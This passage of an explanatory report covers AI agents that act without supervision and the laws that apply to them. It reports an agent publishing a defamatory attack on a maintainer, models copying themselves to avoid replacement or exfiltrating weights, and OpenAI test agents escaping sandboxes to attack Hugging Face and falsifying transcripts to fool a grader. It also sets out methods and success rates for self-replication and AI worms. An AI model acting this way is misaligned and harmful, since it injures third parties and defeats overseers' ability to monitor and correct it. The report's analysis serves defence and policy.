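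Most likely, therefore, nobody ordered this particular attack. But the operator had told the agent to publish often and to answer criticism without asking first, which made an unsupervised attack possible.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. It is less clear when the agent started running. Moltbook opened only two weeks before the attack, so an agent that used the site "early on" had probably not been running for much more than two weeks.

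### Who could have stopped it

The operator had by far the most control. They could have read posts before publication, told the agent to leave a project once a maintainer had declined its code, or shut the agent down. They took one real precaution, which was to give the agent its own machine and accounts. This protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh, because the agent was allowed to publish on the open internet.

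Steinberger could not have stopped MJ Rathbun once it was running, but he could have influenced the attack in advance through OpenClaw's defaults. He could have made agents ask before publishing anything, or prevented them from editing their own SOUL.md. These defaults would have restricted a careless user's agent, but a determined user could have removed any restriction, because OpenClaw's licence lets anyone change the program.

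The companies that provided the models were less able than usual to prevent or stop the attack. Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked on their websites. A provider could try to make its models equally cautious inside agent software, but nobody has established which model wrote the post, and a request for a critical blog post looks much like ordinary work. A provider that noticed the attack could have cancelled the operator's key, but the operator was already switching between several companies' models.

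GitHub could have done more than any of the model providers, because it hosted the agent's account, the matplotlib discussion and the blog. It could have suspended the account and removed the blog, which would have taken down the attack and prevented the agent from submitting more code there. Those steps would not have stopped the program on the operator's machine, which could have opened an account elsewhere. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The record was useful for anyone investigating the case, but it also let people keep finding the accusations.

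The matplotlib maintainers had already declined the code. Their rule kept the unsupervised contribution out of the library but could not control what the agent published on its own site.

Shambaugh wrote soon after the attack that no central actor could shut such agents down. This is true of OpenClaw agents as a group, but in his case the operator could have stopped the agent in seconds, and GitHub could have disrupted it. The main obstacle was that nobody else knew who the operator was. OpenClaw requires no registration, and joining Moltbook took only an unverified account on X. Shambaugh has since called for rules that would let people trace an agent to whoever runs it.

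### OpenClaw under a foundation

On 15 February, while MJ Rathbun was still running, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation now develops the software with him, and version 2.0 came out on 30 August. Vincent Koc, an early contributor, is the foundation's chief architect. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), which points to a November interview with Koc, describes the project as trying to win over large companies. Moltbook is still online and now belongs to Meta.

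Corporate customers have good reason to want stricter defaults. The foundation can set the default permissions and SOUL.md for new installations, but it can't change them on existing ones.

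## Whether a released AI can spread by copying itself

OpenClaw spread to many computers because people installed it, and LLaMA did because people shared its files. A self-replicating AI would set up each new copy itself. By late 2026, researchers had seen several models do this in laboratories, usually after telling them to and always with some help. There is no publicly documented case of an AI sustaining itself and spreading this way outside a test.

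### What each copy needs

Every copy of an agent needs a model, so the agent must either copy the model's weights too or copy only its own software and keep sending requests to a model on a company's servers. Automaton's child agents rely on such servers, so the companies that run the servers can cut the agents off. This is why Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested models whose weights anyone can download.

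An agent that copies its own weights to another machine needs that machine to have enough memory to run them. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up about 2,000. Compressing them to four bits per parameter reduces this to about 7 and 500 gigabytes. A good home computer can therefore run the smaller model, but models that small are generally less capable of breaking into other machines. The larger model would need at least seven high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 25 without compression. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the uncompressed smaller model takes about 37 minutes to transfer and the larger one nearly two days.

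The agent also has to pay for the machine or steal the use of it. If it pays, it has to earn enough to run its copies as well as itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for a single suitable chip at $1 to $2 an hour. The agent that earned $50 in 79 days could have rented one for about two days at most. The agent that reportedly earned $200 in a week could have covered a week's rent at the lowest price, $168, leaving $32 towards a second copy.

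A program can avoid this cost by running on stolen computing power. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a program runs on the machines it has broken into, each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra. But the owners of those machines may notice that something is using their chips, and each copy has to survive long enough to find another machine, break into it and copy itself there.

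### When the number of copies grows

Whether the copies multiply or die out depends on how many new copies each one makes, on average, before somebody stops it, counting only those that survive long enough to copy themselves. Epidemiologists use a similar number to work out whether a disease will spread.

Suppose 100 copies are running. If each makes 0.9 lasting successors on average, the next generation has 90 copies and the one after that has 81. The tenth generation has about 35, and all generations together total about 1,000 copies. If the average is 1.1, the tenth generation has about 259. If it is 2, the tenth generation has 102,400.

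This average can change quickly. In the Spore.fun experiment, it rose from 2 children per agent to 3 over successive generations, then fell to about 0.7, 0.25 and finally zero. Those agents depended on speculators' money, so the figures can't be applied to an agent that steals its computing power, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate from the first two generations.

The experiment by Air and colleagues measured how often AI agents could break into other machines and copy themselves. An open-weight model with 122 billion parameters set up a working copy in 19% of attempts. Its copies then succeeded in 9% of attempts against a second target and 6% against a third. At a 19% success rate, a copy must make at least six attempts to produce more than one new copy on average, and at 6% it must make at least 17. Each successful copying took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take 8.5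 to 17 hours if failed attempts take as long.

A defender who shut down every copy within a few hours could therefore stop the spread at the 6% rate. Many would take much longer, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect a break-in. Even if real servers were ten times harder to copy onto, a copy would need 167 attempts to produce one successor, which would take about a week. But it would need fresh targets, and only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. The calculation also assumes that every successor survives long enough to copy itself. If half don't, each copy needs twice as many attempts.

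### The Fudan University experiments

The first widely discussed test came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers told two agents to "replicate yourself" and left them to work on their own. The agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion) succeeded in nine.

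In March 2025 Pan and colleagues reported a larger study of 32 models, with ten trials each. Eleven models copied themselves at least once. The two best, one from Mistral and one from Alibaba, succeeded in 70% of trials. A Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30%. More capable models generally did better, and no model that scored below a certain level on a general test of ability succeeded.

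A trial counted as a success only if the copy was running separately and answered a tester's greeting. The agent had to work out the steps itself, including finding software that the researchers had deliberately left out. It had 40 minutes if it used a smaller model and two hours if it used a larger one.

The researchers gave the agents a lot of help, however. They told each agent to copy itself, and they specified where to request a new machine and which login details to use. The new "machine" was a closed-off part of the same physical server, with a powerful chip ready for use. The agent didn't have to break in, earn money or avoid anyone trying to stop it, and the copies didn't have to make further copies. So the experiment showed that fairly ordinary models could install themselves on a machine that someone had prepared for them.

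OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could complete only a few of the steps involved in copying themselves. Pan and colleagues thought the companies had underestimated the models by testing them with weak agent software. This may be right, but the companies had not published enough about that software for outsiders to check.

News reports on the study often mixed these results with results from three other scenarios. In one, the researchers told the agent to prevent its process from being killed, and some agents found ways to restart themselves. This was a separate test from the one that 11 models passed. In another, the agent read a notice that a new version would permanently replace it. Some agents then copied themselves to another machine, which the researchers said happened "without explicit instructions". Nobody had told the agents to replicate, but the task did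 ask them to keep the system running during the upgrade, and making a copy was a natural way to do that. In the third, agents had to copy themselves onto a machine with missing software or too little disk space, and some deleted files to make room.

### RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a different approach in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that separately test the skills an AI would need to copy itself. These skills include getting model weights, obtaining money and computing power, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it there. Some tasks involve passing a financial service's identity checks or buying cloud computing time, neither of which Fudan's agents had to do.

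According to Air and colleagues' summary of the original results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That standard is generous, because an agent's first failure might alert a bank or a cloud provider.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

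AISI gave the models simplified versions of the tasks and scored each one separately, so a model that failed one could still start the next. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete all of them in order without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so this conclusion is less reassuring now.

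*SOCK* (2025), a paper proposing a new benchmark, argues that existing tests are too narrow because they often don't measure whether a copy persists, and they give too little weight to limits on computing power and the money to pay for it. These factors determine whether copying continues after the first success.

### Breaking in as well as copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave an AI agent a single instruction to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model and its agent software there. The agent had to find the server's weakness without help.

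Success rates varied widely between models. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters never succeeded, while a newer one with 27 billion succeeded in 33% of attempts on a single chip. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. But the Claude models were installing a copy of Qwen because they had no access to Anthropic's weights, so their results are not evidence that Claude could copy itself. They do show how well a future open-weight model might do.

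All these percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target and succeeded in only 7% of all 124. Such refusals would be little protection in practice, because people routinely publish versions of Qwen that no longer refuse.

The researchers also started the 27-billion-parameter model on a rented machine in Canada and let it continue alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

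Air and colleagues had made self-copying much easier than it would be on the internet. Each server had a suitable chip, one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The agent knew which server to attack, so it never had to search for one. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding powerful servers that are both reachable and easy to enter.

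Guan and colleagues tested part of that search in June. They built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and had an open-weight model plan a separate attack for each machine the worm found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises 15 seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. The worm also used public security notices to exploit three flaws that became known after the model's training ended.

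In this design, only some infected machines need to be able to run the model. Those with powerful chips can run it for copies on weaker machines, which greatly increases the number of possible targets. Defenders can exploit this dependence, because copies on weak machines become useless if they lose contact with every powerful one.

The network was deliberately vulnerable, and nobody was defending it. The researchers also did not try to hide the worm, and they built in ways to contain it. The network had only 33 machines, so the experiment could not show whether the worm would keep finding targets on a larger one.

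### Anthropic's television boxes

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic warned that an AI might soon be able to spread without powerful servers. Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might within months be able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

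*Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, across them. The model ran, but it produced less than half a token (a word or part of a word) per second, so a 1,000-token plan would take more than half an hour. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters worked out how to get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

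The researchers tested spreading separately, on a small network of simulated Android devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the July break-in, completed them all. Stanciuc writes that no other model did, but Zhou and Freeman say "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" did. Anthropic's warning was about small models, which would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

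Anthropic simplified the test by making the break-in easy. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the researchers had removed some security steps. The warning relies on a small model both running on cheap devices and completing every step of the spread, which none has yet done. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 in the simplified test would still have to break into real devices, and Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

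They expect such a replicator to be slow, taking days to double in number. Even so, 15 boxes that doubled every two days would become nearly two million in about five weeks if nothing stopped them. Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices, has already infected more than two million, most of them off-brand television boxes. But Stanciuc reports that even a network of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end AI chips. Such an AI would therefore be hard to get rid of long before it had the computing power to do much difficult work.

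### How far the sceptics are right

In all the experiments, researchers made the task easier for the model. Fudan's researchers supplied the login, Palisade's gave the agent weak servers to attack, and Anthropic made the break-in easy. This is a strong reason not to treat a laboratory success rate as the chance of an outbreak. It is a weaker reason to expect models to keep needing help over the next few years, because researchers have been removing that help one piece at a time. Models had to be given a login in 2025, but by May 2026 they could get their own from a weak server.

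The prompts are open to a similar objection, since a model that copies itself on request is only following an instruction. Up to late 2025, AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests. In the 2026 incidents, none of the Claude models that got online tried to copy itself either. Some of OpenAI's agents sacrificed their own runs, so pursuing a goal evidently doesn't always lead an agent to protect itself.

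Some experiments, however, suggest that a model may copy itself when the situation makes copying useful, although researchers arranged those situations. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. They also cite a study in which more than half the models tested tried to replicate when their assigned work put them under pressure.

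Whether a model would copy itself unprompted hardly matters for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wanted a self-spreading agent could ask for one, just as ChaosGPT's creator told it to destroy humanity. The maker of an open-weight model could not refuse the request.

Some sceptics say self-replicating AI is mostly a new version of an old problem. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) called the threat "less novel than it seems". Worms have spread without AI since the 1980s, and Kimwolf reached two million devices without carrying a model. An AI worm's size is also a disadvantage. Stanciuc notes that it would send large files between devices that don't normally communicate, which internet providers could detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists familiar measures that still stop the spread, including fixing known flaws, cancelling stolen login details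 and dividing a network so that an intruder can't move freely through it.

Copies of an AI are easier to notice in transit than an ordinary worm because they are so large, but they may be harder to keep out. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws it uses usually stops it. Guan and colleagues' worm chose its attacks to suit each machine and learned about new flaws as it spread. Defenders would have to protect machines against any attack the model could work out, and many cheap devices never receive security updates. Even the large transfers are less suspicious between servers used for AI, where people routinely move models.

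### The record outside the laboratory

The cases outside a laboratory that came closest to self-sustaining spread each lacked at least one condition for it. Spore.fun's developers could switch its agents off, Automaton's agents relied on Conway's services, and nobody has reported that OpenAI's agents copied any model's weights.

In October 2026, Anthropic still described self-replicating small models as a future possibility. This is useful evidence that none had yet spread, because researchers arguing that the danger was close would have had strong reason to mention a real case. It doesn't rule out a few copies running unnoticed on neglected machines, or a worm that a criminal group has kept secret. A fast-growing population of copies would be much harder to miss, since it would have to keep transferring gigabytes of weights and breaking into new machines.

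ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic advised people to make their systems harder to infect, but also to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". Replicators could persist without growing rapidly in number. If each copy made one lasting successor on average, the number would stay roughly level, and defenders would have to keep removing copies faster than the survivors could replace them.

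## Who answers for a release

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its test agents' attack on Hugging Face and over dozens of other incidents. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so it is hard to apply laws written for people who mean to break into computers. State laws written for AI companies mostly require a report only after someone has died or been hurt, and they barely apply to private individuals.

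### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad laws that were not written for AI. One of them, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled its customers and the public by falsely assuring them that it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring.

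Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that interferes with the health, comfort or property of many people at once. Bonta argues that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer now has to bear the cost of protecting it from OpenAI's experiments.

Governments have had mixed results with nuisance claims against companies. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers responsible for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it would not extend nuisance law to making and selling a lawful product. California's position is stronger in one respect, since OpenAI was running the agents itself. However, the attack on Hugging Face is over, and a court can order a company to end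 a nuisance only if it is still going on.

That makes the other incidents important. The complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Its introduction doesn't say how many of these incidents the public already knew about. The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), an automated comparison of 14 outlets' coverage, puts the number at 27 and credits the news site NOTUS. If that is right, about two-thirds of the incidents were not public. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes them all as undisclosed, which can't be correct because they include the attack on Hugging Face.

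The total is also a poor measure of how much harm the agents did. A group of 700 agents inside another company's servers could count as one loss of control, the same as a single agent that sends questions to a public chatbot.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, and give up money made through unlawful conduct (disgorgement). He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees.

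The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took in the attack, the total would be $88 million. The court could also count misleading statements, so OpenAI could owe more for what it told people about its tests than for the attack. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, largely by counting individual misleading communications.

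Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title mentions only penalties and equitable relief. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover what the attack cost it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, five days after OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and the day before it resumed.

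These are allegations, and at least one is doubtful. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own staff found Hugging Face's keys among the agents' files and then contacted Hugging Face. The difference doesn't help OpenAI much, since the attack had been over for a week by then.

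Attorneys general from 15 other states wrote to OpenAI separately. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office lists their demands that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show the testing is safe. The attorneys general think OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The coalition is Republican and Bonta is a Democrat, so OpenAI faces pressure from both parties.

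In its announcement, Pennsylvania says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. This is misleading because OpenAI never meant outsiders to have the model, and the agents got out by themselves. The word matters in law because someone who releases a product on purpose has usually made promises about it, unlike someone who loses control of a test. Bonta avoids this problem by relying on OpenAI's statements about its testing.

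### Hacking laws and negligence

A person who did what the agents did to Hugging Face would very probably have committed a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and California's hacking statute applies to someone who does so knowingly. The basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person meant to get access and knew it was unauthorised.

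All three laws require a person with a particular state of mind. An agent isn't legally a person, and no evidence has emerged that the staff who started the tests meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but prosecutors normally have to find employees whose intention or knowledge they can attribute to the company.

This gap doesn't protect criminals who use agents. Someone who tells an agent to break into a bank intends the break-in, even if the agent chooses the method. The gap also doesn't protect the people in charge of an agent once they find out what it is doing. An engineer who learned that an agent was inside a stranger's server and let it carry on could hardly say the access was unintended. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. A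 court would treat the two very differently, because missing a sign is carelessness, while ignoring one can be recklessness or worse.

Negligence doesn't require intent. The injured party has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused it harm. Under the test for reasonable care that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent when its cost (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*).

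On that test, OpenAI's conduct is somewhat hard to defend. It already had a system that monitored agents' reasoning on many of its other training runs, so extending it to these tests would have been fairly cheap. Agents had also got online in May and gained control of a shared service in June, so the chance of another escape was plainly not small.

Pusateri's point that other laboratories face the same challenge is a weak answer to a negligence claim. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios to receive storm warnings, Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Other companies' escapes are also evidence that such escapes were foreseeable, although most became known after the attack on Hugging Face.

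Negligence claims also face a serious limit, because American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses when nobody has been hurt and no property damaged. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Much of Hugging Face's loss was probably staff time spent investigating and replacing keys, and OpenAI could argue that the rule bars compensation for it. A state seeking civil penalties doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't have to prove a loss.

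### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Stolen or altered weights count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, and the same applies to a loss of control. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but such a risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,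 from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen during a test designed to provoke it.

A company could therefore lose the weights of its best model and not have to report it until somebody got hurt. Nobody is known to have been physically injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was surely far below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception comes close to applying, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their transcripts. But the falsified entries that investigators found were small tests, and the agents that discussed falsifying transcripts did so as a way to fool an automated grader, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the clause didn't apply.

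The deadline would also have done little for Australia. An OpenAI agent entered the country's Medicare statistics portal in June, but the 15 days run from discovery, and OpenAI didn't discover the breach until mid-August.

Bonta might also have used SB 53, under which a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. He accuses OpenAI of failing to run the continuous monitoring promised in its Preparedness Framework, but the title page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. One likely reason is that SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, and it would have been harder to prove that a break-in at a model-hosting site created one than to prove that OpenAI misled people.

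New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The bill that New York's legislators passed in 2025 would have covered leaks much better, because it counted the theft, escape or accidental release of weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt, as long as there was evidence of a greater risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in return for changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended act sets a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 but largely follows its definitions, so it covers far fewer kinds of incident than the 2025 bill.

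Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Companies can only report incidents they notice, and OpenAI repeatedly failed to notice them. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI's monitoring system wasn't running on the company's riskiest tests.

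None of these laws was meant for individuals, and nearly all individuals fall below the thresholds. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 5.5 × 10²³, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. The three-hour run that turned a smaller LLaMA into Alpaca used at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a three-millionth of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals with Heretic takes even fewer operations.

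SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but not for posting the company's weights on a message board.

### Open models in European and Chinese law

The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

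Makers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, provided that they publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. A licence that forbids commercial use, as LLaMA's did in 2023, doesn't qualify. Exempt makers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

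This exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The maker must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whatever the licence. The Commission can also ask the maker to withdraw or recall the model, though the maker of an open-weight model could take down only its own copies.

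European reporting rules suit leaks better than California's do. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was injured. Such breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside system. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover agents that escape during testing.

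People who modify a model seldom become responsible for it. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said a modifier generally counts as the maker of a new model only after using more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is more than 3 × 10²⁴, about 100,000 times as much as the Alpaca run. This threshold makes sense for a hospital that adapts a model to its records. But because it depends only on computing power, it doesn't cover a change that removes every refusal in minutes. The Act also exempts people who use an AI system purely for personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on other users.

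New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, so a hobbyist who publishes an altered model will usually not be liable under these rules either.

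China has also treated openness as a reason for lighter rules. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

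Exempting public technology is realistic, since China could not recall models that have been downloaded. But the exemption does not specify how China would treat a model made public by a leak, which is neither an open-source release nor a paper.

### Three people and what they risk

#### Someone who posts leaked weights

The person who put LLaMA on 4chan was in a weaker legal position than most individuals in this field. If Meta had approved their application for the weights, posting them broke Meta's terms. Unpublished weights can also be a trade secret, and US law lets a company sue someone who discloses a secret they had a duty to keep. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, but prosecutors have to prove that the person intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner. That is easier to prove against an engineer who takes files to a rival than against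 someone showing off on a message board.

People who pass the file on are harder to pursue. Someone who knew that the weights were leaked could be liable, but weights that thousands of strangers have downloaded are hardly secret any more. Meta relied on copyright in its takedown notices, but it is doubtful whether copyright covers weights, because a training program, not a person, calculates the numbers. There is similar doubt about code that Claude wrote. Websites still tend to remove files without waiting for a court to decide.

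Compensation is unlikely to match the loss. A company might prove that the person who posted its model online cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, but few individuals could pay even a small part of that. A fraud victim would find it harder to prove a case against that person, because the scam message doesn't show which model wrote it. Companies may also prefer to let the matter drop, as Mistral seems to have done after a customer's employee leaked its model.

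#### Someone who publishes an uncensored model

Publishing an uncensored model is usually legal. Many popular open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, have licences that let anyone alter and republish them. Meta's Llama licences list prohibited uses, which gives the company more grounds to object.

If someone downloads a released model and uses it to write ransomware, a US court would be reluctant to hold the model's publisher responsible. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their services. The companies had offered everyone the same service and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Someone who uploads a general-purpose model for anyone to use could make a similar argument.

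A publisher's advertising could affect whether it is liable. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a copyright case, the Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a tool and promotes its use for infringement can be liable for its users' infringement. Someone who advertises a model as "abliterated for offensive cyber" takes a bigger legal risk than someone who uploads the same file without comment. As with Hugging Face's content policy, the safest course for the uploader is to describe the model more mildly, but this does not protect potential victims.

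Models made to produce sexual images of children are an exception to this tolerance. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, includes an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator adapted for that purpose. A ban like this is workable because the model's purpose is narrow and indefensible. A similar ban would be much harder to write for a language model that will help with both a crime novel and a real burglary.

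#### The owner of an agent that defames a stranger

The owner of an agent has less protection. In February 2026 the OpenClaw agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh after he declined its code. In American law, a private person suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them and was at least negligent about whether it was true. Calling Shambaugh insecure is probably an opinion, which the law protects. The details the agent invented and presented as facts are a better basis for a claim.

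The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. That denial would help against a claim of deliberate lying, but much less against a claim of negligence. The operator had set the agent up to publish often and told it to push back and to answer critics without asking first. A court could well decide that a reasonable person would have checked what the agent wrote about named people.

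The operator's conduct in the days after publication may be more damaging to them. In many American states, someone who knowingly and unreasonably leaves a defamatory statement on property they control can be liable for its continued publication. This operator learned of the criticism soon after publication but let the agent run for six more days while the attack stayed online.

AI companies have defended such cases more successfully. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The only person who saw the answer did not believe it, and the court found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. MJ Rathbun's post, by contrast, was on a public blog without warnings like ChatGPT's, and Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took its side.

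GitHub, which hosted the blog, would probably be immune, because US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. A victim who doesn't know the operator's name can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the host to hand over account details. This takes money and time, and the account may lead only to a disposable email address. The operator in this case at least had an account that investigators could start from, while a person who downloads an uncensored model leaves less behind.

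### The argument over "rogue" agents

Bonta's complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction encouraged by OpenAI's "self-serving statements", and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". At his press conference, he rejected any attempt to "pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

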